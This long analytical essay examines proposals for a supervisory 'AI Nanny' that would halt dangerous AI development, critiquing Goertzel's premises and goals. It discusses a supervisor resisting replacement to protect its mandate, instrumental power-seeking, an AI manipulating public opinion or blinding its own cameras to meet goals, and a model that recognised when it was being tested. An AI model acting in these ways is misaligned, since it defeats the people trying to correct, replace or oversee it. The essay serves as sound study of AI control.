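# Supervisory AI: Proposals to Use One AI System to Slow or Steer the Development of More Capable AI

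## What is a supervisory AI, and why has anyone proposed one?

A supervisory AI is an AI system meant to slow, stop or guide the development of more capable AI. If a laboratory began to train a model stronger than any in existence, the supervisory AI would detect the training run, decide whether to allow it and, if not, end it, for instance by cutting power to the laboratory's computers. The usual aim is to give people time to find out how to build the stronger system safely, after which the supervisor gives up its powers. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel (2011) described the best-known version in *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?*, a mildly superhuman AI that would rule for a limited time, using worldwide surveillance and a large force of robots.

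Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do roughly all the intellectual work that people can. *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk* (Sotala and Yampolskiy, 2015) contrasts it with "narrow" AI, which performs well only in particular domains such as chess. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers defines it as AI at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse.

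An intelligence explosion is the process that might lead from AGI to superintelligence. Designing machines is intellectual work, so a machine that surpassed people at such work could design a better machine than people can, which could then design a still better one. In Chalmers's formal version, if every system can build a successor at least δ times as capable as itself, where δ is a fixed number above 1, then n generations multiply capability by at least δⁿ. With gains of 10 percent per generation, a hundredfold increase takes about 49 generations. If the gains instead halve each generation, from 10 percent to 5 percent to 2.5 percent and so on, capability levels off about a fifth above its starting point. Chalmers thinks such diminishing returns are perhaps the most serious structural obstacle to an explosion, though he doubts that they will prevent one. A supervisory AI is meant to interrupt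 this process before it leads to the upheaval that Goertzel calls "the Singularity".

Alignment means making an AI system reliably pursue what its makers or users intend. The older term Friendly AI refers to something more ambitious, a superintelligence whose goals stay good for humanity as it improves itself. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2001) ruled out any solution that depends on the AI having limited intelligence, because he expected such solutions to work for a while and then fail utterly. Goertzel's AI Nanny depends on that kind of limit, and he is betting that it would work for long enough to be worthwhile.

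### The problem it is supposed to solve

Goertzel's case has five premises:

1. Nobody can in practice halt the advance of technology.
2. As technology advances, individuals and small groups can do more damage with less intelligence and fewer resources.
3. People will become less and less able to monitor development worldwide and to head off disasters.
4. An AI Nanny is significantly easier to build than a technology that would very probably bring about a good Singularity.
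5. A permanent or very long restraint on new technology is undesirable.

He called the fifth a value judgement and the other four likely but uncertain. He worried about synthetic biology and nanotechnology as well as AI, and described a scenario in which a few hundred brilliant, disaffected young scientists join forces with terrorists.

Goertzel thinks human institutions, which are slow and divided, cannot hold technology back. The third premise limits the first to those institutions, so it does not rule out using an AI Nanny for the same purpose. He wrote that if the United States stopped work on AI, synthetic biology and nanotechnology, China and Russia would most likely see an opportunity rather than an example to follow. Chalmers met the same reasoning at West Point, the US military academy, when he discussed with cadets and staff whether the government might block AI of greater than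 human ability. The consensus was that it would not, because blocking it at home would only raise the chance that a foreign power built it first. The conversation is weak evidence of what a government would do, but it shows that this reasoning comes naturally to people trained to think about rivals.

Sotala and Yampolskiy point out that making some AGIs safe is not enough. An adequate plan also needs a mechanism to ensure that nearly all AGIs are either safe from the start or unable to do considerable harm. Even if one laboratory solves the alignment problem for its own system, people can still be harmed by a system from a less careful laboratory.

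*Keep the Future Human* (2023) rejects the first premise, that superhuman AGI is inevitable. It proposes that human institutions count the computing power used for AI, cap it, and make developers strictly liable for harm from the most dangerous systems. Because a handful of companies make the specialised hardware, on this view the rules can be enforced through the existing supply chain, and the main thing lacking is political will. Much of the disagreement depends on whether dangerous AI will continue to need scarce hardware. If it does, Goertzel's second premise is weak for AI, because the hardware gives ordinary regulation something to control. His pessimism looks better founded if a small group can one day do the same work on cheap machines.

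Even then, the need for agreement remains, because the supervisor first has to be installed. Goertzel conceded that this would take either more cooperation among the most powerful governments than existed at the time, or one party imposing an AI Nanny on everyone else without permission. He expected cooperation to become easier once leaders saw the dangers clearly. If he is right, the same change of mind would also make it easier to get a treaty without an AI Nanny.

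### The alternatives of 2011

Goertzel came to the AI Nanny, in his words "gradually and reluctantly", after going through what other futurists had recommended.

The inventor Ray Kurzweil favoured "fine-grained relinquishment", which means giving up selected dangerous lines of research while the rest of technology proceeds. He recognised that it would be hard to decide how narrowly to define the banned research, but thought it could be done. Goertzel doubted this, because regulators are slow and a selective ban gets harder to enforce as the forbidden work gets cheaper. He suspected that fine-grained relinquishment would need an AI Nanny to enforce it. According to Sotala and Yampolskiy, Kurzweil also thought that regulation and partial relinquishment might be insufficient for AGI, and that the best available course was to foster good values in the society from which AGI would emerge.

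Bill Joy, a computer scientist, and Bill McKibben, an environmental writer, wanted a much broader relinquishment. They argued that technology had gone far enough and that going much further would make humans obsolete or destroy them. Goertzel complained that they said little about how to carry this out in a world of competing states and corporations.

Yudkowsky recommended building Friendly AI first. Goertzel did not object to the goal, and agreed that such a system would give nearly everyone what they wanted. But he thought it would take astounding breakthroughs in mathematics and science, while human-level AI might arrive through a series of moderate ones. If so, the dangerous technology would arrive first, and some other safeguard would be needed until Friendly AI could be built.

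The AI researcher Hugo de Garis accepted that advanced AI would probably replace humanity and urged people to see this as desirable. He called this attitude "Cosmist" and its opposite, which puts human survival first, "Terran". He dismissed a third, "Cyborgist" option, in which people merge with their machines, as largely delusory, because a grain of sand could in principle compute so much more than all human brains together that the human part of any hybrid would soon stop mattering. Goertzel did not dispute the Cosmist's values, but pointed out that an accident might wipe out all intelligence on Earth and leave no successors. Sotala and Yampolskiy add the philosopher Nick Bostrom's point that highly intelligent successors might lack consciousness, humour, love, friendship, or much else that people value. So even someone content to see humanity replaced has a reason to want it to happen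 slowly and carefully.

None of this shows that an AI Nanny would work. Goertzel argues only that it is better than the other options, and his argument depends on whether his low estimate of those options is right.

### Where the idea came from

The statistician I. J. Good described the intelligence explosion in 1965 and called the first "ultraintelligent machine" the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Gizmodo notes that people who quote the passage tend to leave out this condition, along with the paper's opening claim that human survival depends on building such a machine early. The idea that an AI might help control AI is therefore as old as the idea of an intelligence explosion, although Good wanted to build the ultraintelligent machine soon and advocates of supervisory AI want to wait.

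Yudkowsky's "Sysop Scenario" of 2001 comes closer. He imagined a future in which each group has its own superintelligence, built to its own definition of Friendliness, and compared this to turning over cards in a deck, where an aggressor eventually comes up. Strong defences would not solve the problem, because a ruling class could create and torture sentient beings behind them and nobody could intervene. Yudkowsky therefore thought it likely that a Friendly AI would become a kind of operating system for the Solar System, unobtrusive until someone tried to attack a neighbour or create a mind in order to abuse it. It would even watch for the creation of a "tormentable AI" on a home computer. Such a system would supervise AI development, but it would arrive only after people had solved Friendly AI, whereas the AI Nanny is supposed to arrive before then.

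The political concept comes from Bostrom, who uses "singleton" to mean a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, able to prevent any threat to its own supremacy. Bostrom (1998), a mailing-list message, explained that the word does not imply a single mind. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom 2005), a note that a journal printed in 2006, counts a democratic world republic and a world dictatorship as possible singletons, along with a superintelligent machine that acts only as "a subtle enforcer of certain background conditions". A singleton can solve coordination problems, such as dangerous arms races, that independent powers may be unable to solve. But if it goes bad, no rival or neighbour remains to correct it, and surveillance technology might make it permanent. An AI Nanny strong enough to stop every competitor would be a singleton or close to one, but a supervisory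 AI that enforced a treaty, and that the signatory states could switch off, would not be.

Chalmers's 2010 article directly prompted Goertzel's academic paper. Chalmers argued that superintelligence will come within centuries unless there are "defeaters", meaning anything that keeps intelligent systems from using their capacity to create further intelligent systems. Situational defeaters include disasters and shortages of resources. Motivational defeaters, which Chalmers considered the most likely, include disinclination and active prevention, perhaps by legal, financial or military means. He also suggested that AI systems somewhat above the human level might do the preventing. If the first such system greatly values creating still greater ones, an intelligence explosion may well be inevitable, but if other systems precede it, they may be able to restrain it.

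Goertzel's *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity* (2012) presents the AI Nanny as one plausible way humans could deliberately bring about a motivational defeater. Its abstract allows for an AI Nanny that prevents the Singularity permanently as well as one that only delays it, which fits poorly with the fifth premise from the year before. The wiki of LessWrong, an online forum, likewise lists three possible durations: until a set date, until set conditions hold, or permanently. Chalmers, in a reply to his commentators also titled *The Singularity*, had doubts about whether anyone could finish an AI Nanny in time, but thought the idea deserved serious consideration.

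### Two things that are not supervisory AI

A monitor that checks one model's outputs differs from a supervisory AI. In the laboratory of the opening example, it would read what an existing model produces and block whatever looks harmful. It could not observe the laboratory across the street or control what either laboratory trains next. The difference affects which objections apply. *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016) argues from computability theory that there are mathematical limits to using one AI to guarantee that another carries no catastrophic risk. This is a direct problem for a monitor meant to certify a superintelligence as harmless. A supervisor that forbids every training run above a certain size avoids the problem because it need not predict how the resulting model would behave, but a supervisor that must allow safe projects and stop only unsafe ones faces it again.

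A human agency is not a supervisory AI either, even if it relies on very sophisticated programs to count chips or flag suspicious activity, because officials decide how to respond. Sotala and Yampolskiy describe several proposals for such agencies, including boards that would review AGI research much as ethics boards review medical research. In the most detailed proposal, a treaty would require states to regulate a line of research, or even temporarily prohibit it, once a body of experts found a reasonable level of concern. *Keep the Future Human* also falls into this category. The distinction can blur in practice, because an official who approves every recommendation of a program without being able to check any of them is in effect letting the program decide.

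### How the proposals differ

Proposals for supervisory AI vary along three dimensions: how capable the supervisor is, what it can see and what it may do.

The proposed supervisors range in capability from narrow "AI police", which would do little more than recognise forbidden projects, to Yudkowsky's full superintelligence. Goertzel's AI Nanny lies in between, although his "mildly superhuman" allows for a system as far above people as people are above apes. Sotala and Yampolskiy give a reason to build a more capable supervisor. They expect AGIs to gain great power eventually, even if progress is gradual, so humans and narrow AI could not handle enforcement by themselves. But a more capable supervisor would also be more dangerous if its designers made a mistake.

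The supervisor might monitor only large data centres that have registered with it, or all internet traffic, or the physical world as well. How much it needs to monitor depends on the earlier question of what hardware dangerous training requires. It can leave private life alone if that training needs a warehouse full of rare chips, but it has to monitor homes if a home computer is enough.

A supervisory AI might only be able to alert human officials, or it might have the power to refuse access to computing power, shut machines down or, in Goertzel's version, send robots. A supervisor that can only withhold computing power will sometimes block a harmless project, but someone can appeal and try again the following month. A mistake may be much harder to reverse if the supervisor commands robots and has orders to prevent any threat to its own mandate.

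## How was Goertzel's AI Nanny meant to work?

In 2011 Goertzel described the AI Nanny in a list of features, ending with a set of seven preprogrammed goals. He warned that the list was simplified and meant to indicate a general class of systems rather than a settled design, but it is specific enough to test against cases.

### Its mind and its powers

The AI Nanny would have general intelligence somewhat above the human level, so that it could understand what researchers were doing at least as well as they did. When critics asked how it would recognise a technology smarter than itself in time to stop it, Goertzel told them to imagine a friendly, highly intelligent person supervising a room full of chimps. The comparison works only if the researchers have no help from advanced AI. A laboratory with AI assistants nearly as intelligent as the AI Nanny would be much harder to supervise, so the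 AI Nanny would have to restrict those assistants too. The comparison also suggests a problem of control, because chimps cannot correct or dismiss their supervisor. *Narrow AI Nanny*, which proposes a supervisor made of narrow AI, objects that Goertzel's version "is still superintelligent, and is not easy to control".

The AI Nanny would be connected to powerful surveillance systems all over the world, online and in physical space. It would also control a massive contingent of robots and be linked to home and building automation, robot factories and self-driving cars. Nearly everything Goertzel names is civilian equipment. The system could close a laboratory without soldiers by locking the doors and stopping the cars outside. It could also use the factories to make more robots, and it would control the homes of people who wanted to switch it off.

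The AI Nanny would also have an architecture with an explicit, written list of goals. It would estimate how far each available action would advance those goals and choose the best. Goertzel named three research systems of this general type, OpenCog (his own), MicroPsi and LIDA, and thought that turning such an AGI into an AI Nanny would probably not be very difficult. He expected more trouble with an AGI copied from the human brain, because its designers would understand its inner workings less well. By that standard, the leading AI of 2026 is poorly suited to becoming an AI Nanny. In *Avoiding AGI Catastrophe, Part 1*, Goertzel calls the transformer, the kind of neural network behind current language models, pretty much a black box whose goals people have to infer from its behaviour. A developer can tell such a model not to change its goals, but the model contains no readable list of goals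 for that instruction to protect.

### The seven goals

In slightly shortened form, the goals are:

1. A strong inhibition against changing its preprogrammed goals.
2. A strong inhibition against rapid changes to its own general intelligence.
3. A mandate to hand control of the world to a more intelligent AI within 200 years.
4. A mandate to help end disease, involuntary death and practical shortages of useful things such as food, water, housing and computers.
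5. A mandate to prevent technologies that would threaten its ability to pursue its other goals.
6. A strong inhibition against any action whose result a strong majority of people would oppose if they knew of it beforehand.
7. A mandate to be open-minded when intelligent, thoughtful people suggest that it may have misread its goals.

None of these goals directly requires the AI Nanny to stop dangerous AI. That job follows from its mandate to prevent threats to its other goals, since a hostile superintelligence or an engineered plague would wreck the effort to end disease and death. But the mandate covers threats to the AI Nanny's goals, which may differ from threats to people. The AI Nanny would have to ban encryption that blocked its surveillance, even if the encryption harmed nobody. It would have no orders to stop a drug that made factory workers docile if the drug threatened none of the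 seven goals.

Several critics asked why the AI Nanny would keep its original goals instead of becoming a dictator. Goertzel replied that greed and the corrupting effect of power belong to human psychology, and that a system built to pursue certain goals has no automatic reason to change them. Even if he is right, an AI can seek power without changing its goals. Sotala and Yampolskiy report an argument by Bostrom and the AI researcher Steve Omohundro that extra resources and self-preservation are useful for almost any goal. Goertzel answered that Omohundro's reasoning applies to an AI competing for survival with others of about equal strength, which the AI Nanny would not be. In Sotala and Yampolskiy's version, however, the argument depends on what is useful to the AI, whether or not it has competitors. The AI Nanny would also have explicit orders to protect its position.

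The limit on the AI Nanny's intelligence applies only to rapid change. If capability could be measured on a single scale and grew by 1 percent a year, it would increase about sevenfold over 200 years. Whether that growth would break the limit depends on how the designers define "rapidly".

The AI Nanny would apply the majority rule by predicting what people would think, without holding a vote. The rule would restrain it from acts that nearly everyone would hate, but would not protect a minority of a third. The rule also covers only actions, so the AI Nanny could perhaps disappoint a large majority by doing nothing.

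The AI Nanny's open-mindedness applies only to misreadings of its goals. If the designers were wrong to choose 200 years, an AI Nanny that understood the goal perfectly would have no misreading to correct. Goertzel conceded that it might misread even the instruction to be open-minded, and then misinterpret everything else without listening to anyone. When one critic asked what would happen if somebody noticed a fatal flaw shortly after the launch, when it was too late to undo the mistake, Goertzel answered only "Oops."

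The permanent version in the 2012 paper, *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity*, could not keep the mandate to hand over control to a more intelligent AI. The name would not fit it either, since Goertzel chose "nanny" because a nanny leaves when the children have grown up. In his 2011 essay, Goertzel concluded that trying to build an AI Nanny is probably a good idea, whereas the paper's abstract suggests only that people may come to want one.

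### A conflict in year 40

Suppose the AI Nanny has been in control for 40 years when a research team finishes designing a more intelligent AI. The team believes the design is safe, has a long technical argument to support this, and asks for the computers to build it.

The mandate to prevent threatening technologies gives the AI Nanny a reason to reject a design for a more intelligent AI, even if the design is perfectly safe for people. The new AI could take the robots and the surveillance network away from the AI Nanny, which could then no longer pursue its other goals.

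The mandate to hand over control is a reason to let the team proceed, because the AI Nanny can only hand over to a more intelligent AI if somebody builds one. But with 160 years left, it can turn away this team and the next one without violating the mandate. Near the deadline it would have to accept whatever more intelligent AI was available, since the goal does not require the successor to be safe. Goertzel's comments make the timing less clear. The words "within 200 years" permit a handover in year 40, but when he considered people discovering how to build a Friendly AI after only 20 years, he accepted that they would have to wait another 180 and recommended patience. On that reading, the team has to wait until year 200.

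Applying the majority rule requires forecasting public opinion. The AI Nanny should not hand control to the new AI if, say, 70 percent of people would oppose being governed by it, nor close the laboratory if 70 percent would be angry to learn of the closure. Both majorities could exist at once, and the rule would have no effect if opinion were evenly divided. People's reactions would also depend on whether they thought the design was safe, which is the question in dispute.

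The mandate to end disease and death could be a reason to let the team go ahead or to refuse. Goertzel (2023), in *Don’t Shut Down AI Development*, put the number of deaths from diseases of ageing at about 130,000 a day. At that rate, about 7.6 billion people would die during a wait of 160 years. In 2011 he had assumed that nobody would die during the wait if the AI Nanny was working well. If the AI Nanny has not cured ageing by year 40, and the new AI could, the mandate is a strong reason to let the team go ahead. But if the team is wrong about safety, the new AI might kill everyone, and the mandate is then a reason to refuse.

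The other three goals limit how the AI Nanny could resolve the difficulty. It must consider the team's suggestion that it has misread its orders, but it need not agree. It must not rewrite its goals to remove the conflict, or quickly make itself intelligent enough to check a design for a mind more capable than its own.

Goertzel's list has no order of priority, and the outcome depends on that order. If preventing threats comes first, the laboratory closes. If the handover comes first, the team may get its computers, though perhaps not for 160 years. If the majority rule comes first, the outcome depends on a prediction about public opinion. Leaving out the order is reasonable in a sketch of a class of systems, but without it we can't tell what the AI Nanny would do in the situation it exists to prepare for. A working program would need priorities or numerical weights to compare actions, and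 whoever wrote them would in effect be deciding who governs after year 40.

The designers might try to fix this by exempting any AI that passes a safety test. They would then have to write the test into the goals at the start, before anyone knows what it should contain, or let people add it later, which conflicts with the inhibition against changing the goals. Exempting any AI that a designated human institution approves would avoid both problems, but it would give the institution the final say over which AI succeeds the AI Nanny.

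### What the five premises leave out

Goertzel derived his conclusion from the five premises listed in the previous section, four empirical and one a value judgement. Someone could accept all five and still expect an AI Nanny to be a disaster, because a system can be easier to build than Friendly AI without being safe.

The argument also needs the premise that trying to build an AI Nanny has a better expected result than the alternatives. Goertzel supplied this premise in his replies to critics. He wrote that the question is whether the project is "better than the alternatives", and that nobody should expect it to be absolutely safe.

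A little algebra shows how much this premise has to carry. Let A be the value of the future if nobody builds an AI Nanny, G its value with one that works, and B its value with one that goes wrong. Suppose that an attempt has probability p of producing a working AI Nanny and probability q of producing a bad one, and that otherwise it produces nothing and leaves the world as it was. Ignoring the cost of the work, the attempt is worth making if

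p(G − A) > q(A − B).

For example, if G is 100, B is 0 and A is 50, the attempt makes sense when a working AI Nanny is more likely than a bad one. If A is 20 instead, it makes sense even when a bad one is three times as likely as a working one. If A is 80, a working one has to be more than four times as likely as a bad one.

The inequality depends on how often an AI Nanny, once built, turns out well, so the claim that one is easier to build than Friendly AI does little to settle whether it holds. The claims about unstoppable technology, cheap means of destruction and failing human oversight are all reasons to think A is low. A reader who finds them exaggerated should want much better odds before supporting the attempt.

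### Can anyone halt progress?

Goertzel's first premise is that halting the exponential advance of technology is not feasible. That is very likely true of technology as a whole, but few people propose to stop all of it. A more relevant alternative to an AI Nanny is for human institutions to temporarily slow the development of the most capable AI, and the premise supports his case only if it rules this out.

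Economic and military incentives support Goertzel's view. Sotala and Yampolskiy point out that as narrow AI takes over routine tasks, the remaining work requires flexibility, which makes AGI even more profitable. Armed forces also want automation. In 2000 the US Congress instructed the military to make a third of its deep-strike aircraft unmanned by 2010 and a third of its ground combat vehicles unmanned by 2015.

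The first prominent appeal for a pause, an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, failed to stop the laboratories. The institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) explain that the letter asked developers to stop training models larger than GPT-4 for six months, while leaving other AI research and existing products alone. The heads of two leading AI companies, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Sam Altman of OpenAI, did not sign it, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race*.

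By September 2026 both men favoured slowing down. Amodei published a plan for pacing the development of the most capable models, and Altman and Elon Musk backed it. Amodei thought even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk if researchers used it for alignment work, but he insisted he did not mean a halt to training. OpenAI had already paused training of its newest model, GPT-6 Astra, for just over two weeks.

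This shows that a company can stop, but also that the pressure to resume is strong. According to 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (2026), the researchers who tested Astra told OpenAI that they could not tell whether it was safe, partly because it recognised about half the time that it was being tested. OpenAI released it anyway. 80,000 Hours argues that no company wants to slow down first, because each week of delay lets rivals win over customers, investors and researchers. OpenAI's safety framework, as revised in 2025, allows the company to relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

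Scientists have sometimes shown more restraint. Homeland Security Newswire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* cites the 1975 Asilomar conference, which did much to keep research on new DNA technologies from getting ahead of the understanding of their risks. The article argues that commercial rivals rarely show such restraint, and adds that President Trump rejected calls for a slowdown for fear of losing ground to China, as Chalmers's audience at West Point would have predicted.

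A government can impose a stop whether or not companies want one. In June 2026 the US government banned Claude Fable, an Anthropic model. Shapira, in *Why I'm Happy the Government BANNED Claude Fable*, welcomed this as proof that governments can pause AI, although he thought the officials had bad motives and had handled it like a "clown show". The ban is a precedent, but a narrow one, because it concerned one model from one company and, as Shapira noted, took no account of China or a treaty. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* reports that by late November a member of Congress was demanding a pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence, and that even Meta's chief AI officer wanted the industry to question whether superintelligence is inevitable.

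Voluntary pauses have lasted weeks, and nobody has yet tried a binding international one. This is too little evidence to show that human institutions could hold back AI for decades. But it does not show that they could never gain the year or two that Amodei hopes for, which Goertzel's first premise would also have to rule out.

Constantin (2026), in *DealBook AGI panel*, reports that the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks called for a pause in training the most capable models, and the brain-implant entrepreneur Max Hodak objected that a ban would require "an exhaustive surveillance state". If Hodak is right, this counts against a ban, but it is not a reason to prefer an AI Nanny, which would also involve worldwide surveillance. Supporters of an AI Nanny need to point to some other advantage over a treaty, such as quicker or more impartial enforcement.

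### Does destruction keep getting cheaper?

Goertzel's second premise is that individuals and groups can do more and more damage with less intelligence and fewer resources. In AI, the cost of reaching a fixed level of capability tends to fall. If it halved every year, a system that costs a billion dollars now would cost about a million in ten years. But the most capable systems are becoming more expensive. *All Watched Over* (2026), a blog essay, observes that AI systems and their data centres keep growing because developers increase intelligence by using more computing power, data and energy. A small group will therefore usually be some years behind the leading companies, so the premise matters most where an AI that many years behind could still cause a catastrophe.

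Goertzel's later writing contains arguments on both sides. In 2023 he discussed an experiment in which chemists had used AI to find 40,000 possible chemical weapons in six hours. Goertzel thought this was much less frightening than it sounded. He wrote that terrorists have enough information about chemical agents but have trouble buying them. The new compounds were also variations on a known agent, so a company hired to make one would soon recognize it and refuse. This is a good objection to his own second premise, because easier access to intelligence does not automatically make the other ingredients easier to get. He made an exception for a future AGI capable of real invention.

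Three years later, that exception worried Goertzel more. He imagined that a terrorist group with an AI a tenth as generally intelligent as the leading system might be able to make a germ that killed most of humanity while the group's members hid in a bunker for a month. The two positions are consistent if practical obstacles protect people until AI can get around them. He did not estimate when that would happen.

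The premise also leaves out defence. If defenders' tools improve as quickly as attackers', cheaper weapons need not lead to more damage. In 2026 Goertzel listed several factors that decide which side gains, including how soon harm follows an attack and whether defenders can see the attack coming, have a remedy, and can trace the attacker. The second premise is therefore most convincing for engineered germs, because nobody can recall a virus once it is loose, whereas engineers can repair a hacked computer. Even with germs, companies could provide some of the protection by refusing suspicious orders, which does not require an AI Nanny.

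### From the AI Nanny to decentralised AGI

Goertzel wrote that the idea of an AI Nanny irritated him, and he agreed with critics that it was odious. He argued that government is odious too, but that without it gangs of armed thugs would impose something worse. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because people can vote out or overthrow a government, while an AI Nanny would be instructed to prevent any technology that might let them replace it. Goertzel challenged his critics to name an alternative "less odious and still at least moderately realistic". He ends the 2011 essay with a "call to brains", as opposed to a call to arms, asking people to think about how to engineer an AI Nanny and about alternatives.

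In 2017 Goertzel founded SingularityNET, a platform for running AI on many computers with no central owner or controller. He declined to sign the Future of Life Institute's 2023 letter calling for a pause in AI development. He argued that a pause would only make those who complied fall behind and lose their influence over the technology, and that the right response was to build open, democratically governed AGI before the big companies built theirs. He also thought a pause was pointless because large language models could not become AGI and would almost certainly remain unable to make big creative leaps beyond their training data. His later remarks weaken this reason. In 2026 he wrote that each generation of coding agents was already helping to build the next, which he saw as the early stages of recursive self-improvement.

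His forecasts have also left less time for an AI Nanny. In 2011 he thought that one could exist in a couple of decades, or around 2031, if people really tried. In a May 2026 debate, *Ben Goertzel Wants to Build AGI Even FASTER*, Shapira recorded his date for AGI as 2029. Goertzel had written in 2023 that an AGI as good as a smart human at computer science, mathematics and engineering would need at most a few years to upgrade its intelligence massively. If both estimates are right, people would have to finish a mildly superhuman supervisor and install it worldwide within those few years, before anyone built something stronger. He told Shapira that beneficial superintelligence might be the only way to keep humanity from destroying itself. He also admitted that he had tried, without quite succeeding, to convince himself that a superintelligence would very probably arrive at compassionate values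 even if it started out nasty.

The first part of *Avoiding AGI Catastrophe*, Goertzel's fullest recent argument, begins with the need for scarce hardware, which he calls the chokepoint. He thinks that if AGI can run on ordinary, scattered machines, no one could enforce a pause without "some sort of extreme global fascist regime". He has designed his system, Hyperon, to run on ordinary machines. If it succeeds, he will have helped make his second premise true of AI, and careless developers will benefit along with careful ones. His main objection to an enforced pause will no longer hold if Hyperon fails and AGI continues to need enormous data centres.

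Goertzel proposes a network with many participants instead of a single supervisor. The participants could inspect the reasoning of the network's AI systems, look for signs of misuse and repair weaknesses together. Someone might copy the code for a harmful purpose, but the copy should fall behind because it would lose access to the shared knowledge that the whole network keeps updating. His *Avoiding AGI Catastrophe, Part 2* proposes a cryptographic method to make such copying harder. He admits that a determined state might rebuild enough of the network's advantages for itself. He also admits that wealthy participants might capture the network's governance, a problem he regards as unsolved.

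Goertzel remains suspicious of slowdowns led by the large companies. In *The Depth-Psychology of Dario’s Precalculatedly Abortive “AI Slowdown”*, published two days after Amodei's plan, Goertzel (2026) agreed that developers were proceeding without adequate care, but saw sincere worry mixed with self-interest and elitism. He leads SingularityNET and concedes that he has a stake of his own.

Goertzel's decentralised network is weakest against the danger that most motivated the AI Nanny. An AI Nanny with worldwide surveillance would at least have had a chance to stop the disaffected scientists in his 2011 scenario before they released anything. Goertzel writes that even the network's fastest response cannot "un-release a pathogen".

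## Can a safe supervisor be built before the alignment problem is solved?

An AI Nanny could stop a dangerous project only if it did what its builders intended. Goertzel's fourth premise is that building one is significantly easier than building a technology with a "predictably high probability" of leading to a good Singularity. In *Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import* (2012), Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon suspected that a "Nanny AI" is FAI-complete, or nearly so. A problem is FAI-complete if solving it requires solving all the problems of Friendly AI (FAI). If they are right, an AI Nanny cannot give people more time for research on Friendly AI, because they would have to finish that research before building one.

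Goertzel requires reliability only of the technology that brings about the Singularity, but his argument works only if both systems are reliable. Even with that requirement, strict FAI-completeness is a very strong claim. A Friendly AI has to keep good goals indefinitely, however intelligent it becomes, while an AI Nanny has to keep acceptable goals for 200 years at a limited level of intelligence, so some problems of Friendly AI probably don't arise for an AI Nanny. But the premise is that the two projects differ significantly in difficulty, and it fails if they share the hardest problems.

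The suspicion rests on three difficulties. The developers have to specify the AI's goals precisely, and those goals have to survive any changes the AI makes to itself and keep their meaning when its understanding of the world changes.

### Specifying the goals

*Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* (Muehlhauser and Helm, 2012) uses a "Golem Genie" to explain the first difficulty. This unstoppable genie asks for a set of moral principles and then enforces them throughout the universe exactly as stated. Told to minimise human suffering, it painlessly kills everyone so that nobody is left to suffer. If told to satisfy human desires, it may find it easiest to rewire people until they desire nothing except to lie on the ground. The trouble comes from combining great power with literalness, because the genie finds efficient methods that people did not expect and lacks the common sense to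 reject them.

The AI Nanny's goals leave similar openings. One goal is to help end involuntary death, which the AI Nanny could do by curing diseases or by persuading people to accept death, which would make their deaths voluntary. Its inhibition against acts that a strong majority would oppose should rule out the second method, but the AI Nanny could change the majority's views first. Muehlhauser and Helm quote a warning from Chalmers about an AI that fulfils human values "by changing our values". The designers could forbid manipulation, but they would have to define it so that the AI Nanny could still explain its decisions to the public.

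The AI Nanny's task is easier in one respect than that of Muehlhauser and Helm's genie. The genie needs a moral theory that covers every situation and applies forever, whereas the AI Nanny needs a policy that people can live with for two centuries. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues that values are too complex and too implicit for anyone to express as a mathematical function. If so, nobody could give either system a complete statement of human values, but only the AI Nanny might manage without one.

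Goertzel called imprecise goals a tough problem without a perfect solution. He recommended getting a feel for how an AI Nanny behaves before giving it too much power. Trials would reveal many mistakes, such as a habit of closing harmless laboratories, but they are less useful for finding mistakes that a system can make only with great power. A system in a test facility cannot change the opinions of billions of people, so its good behaviour there is weak evidence that it would leave those opinions alone once it could change them.

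### When the AI's picture of the world changes

An AI plans with a model of the world, which researchers call its ontology, and its goals refer to things in that model. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) examines what happens when the AI adopts a better model that no longer contains those things. For example, an AI might have the goal of keeping a room at a certain temperature, which it understands through classical physics as a matter of moving atoms. If it adopts quantum physics, atoms are no longer clearly defined objects, and its new model may not include them. The AI then cannot tell which states of the world satisfy its goal until it translates the goal into the new model.

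In De Blanc's worked example, an agent believes that a corridor has four positions, and its goal is to stand at the right-hand end. It can move left or right, and can see whether it is at the left end, at the right end or somewhere between. It then discovers that there are five positions. The original goal is a function U that scores each of the four old positions. If a function φ translates the new positions to the old ones, the agent can score a new position s as U(φ(s)).

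To find φ, de Blanc's program searches for the translation under which each model best predicts the movements and observations in the other. It matches the two ends of the new corridor to the two ends of the old one. It splits the middle position, which has no counterpart, about evenly between the old second and third positions. The right-hand end keeps its score of 1 and every other position gets 0, so the agent goes where its designer would want.

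The example works out well because the goal refers to an end of the corridor. If the goal had been to stand at the second position from the left, the same translation would give the new second position a score of 1 and the new middle position a score of about 0.5. The designer, who never thought about a fifth position, might have wanted the middle one to score 1 or 0. Nothing in the original goal makes the method's answer correct. De Blanc regards the method as ad hoc, and it needs too much computation for large models.

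A supervisor running for 200 years would face harder cases. Goertzel hopes eventually to make multiple copies of himself. If each copy counts as a person, someone with enough computers could create the "strong majority of humans" whose opposition the AI Nanny must respect. But if copies do not count, deleting a thousand of them would not count as causing any human deaths. Limiting the AI Nanny's intelligence does not avoid this problem, because the problem comes from changes in the world. An official appointed in 1826 to control dangerous technologies would have had no concept of a computer virus or an edited gene.

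One way around the problem is to define the goal in terms of the AI's own sensory inputs, which keep the same form when its theories change. De Blanc rejects this because people care about the world itself, and an AI might manipulate its inputs instead of changing the world. For example, a supervisor whose goal is to see no forbidden projects could turn off its cameras.

### What the limit on self-improvement removes

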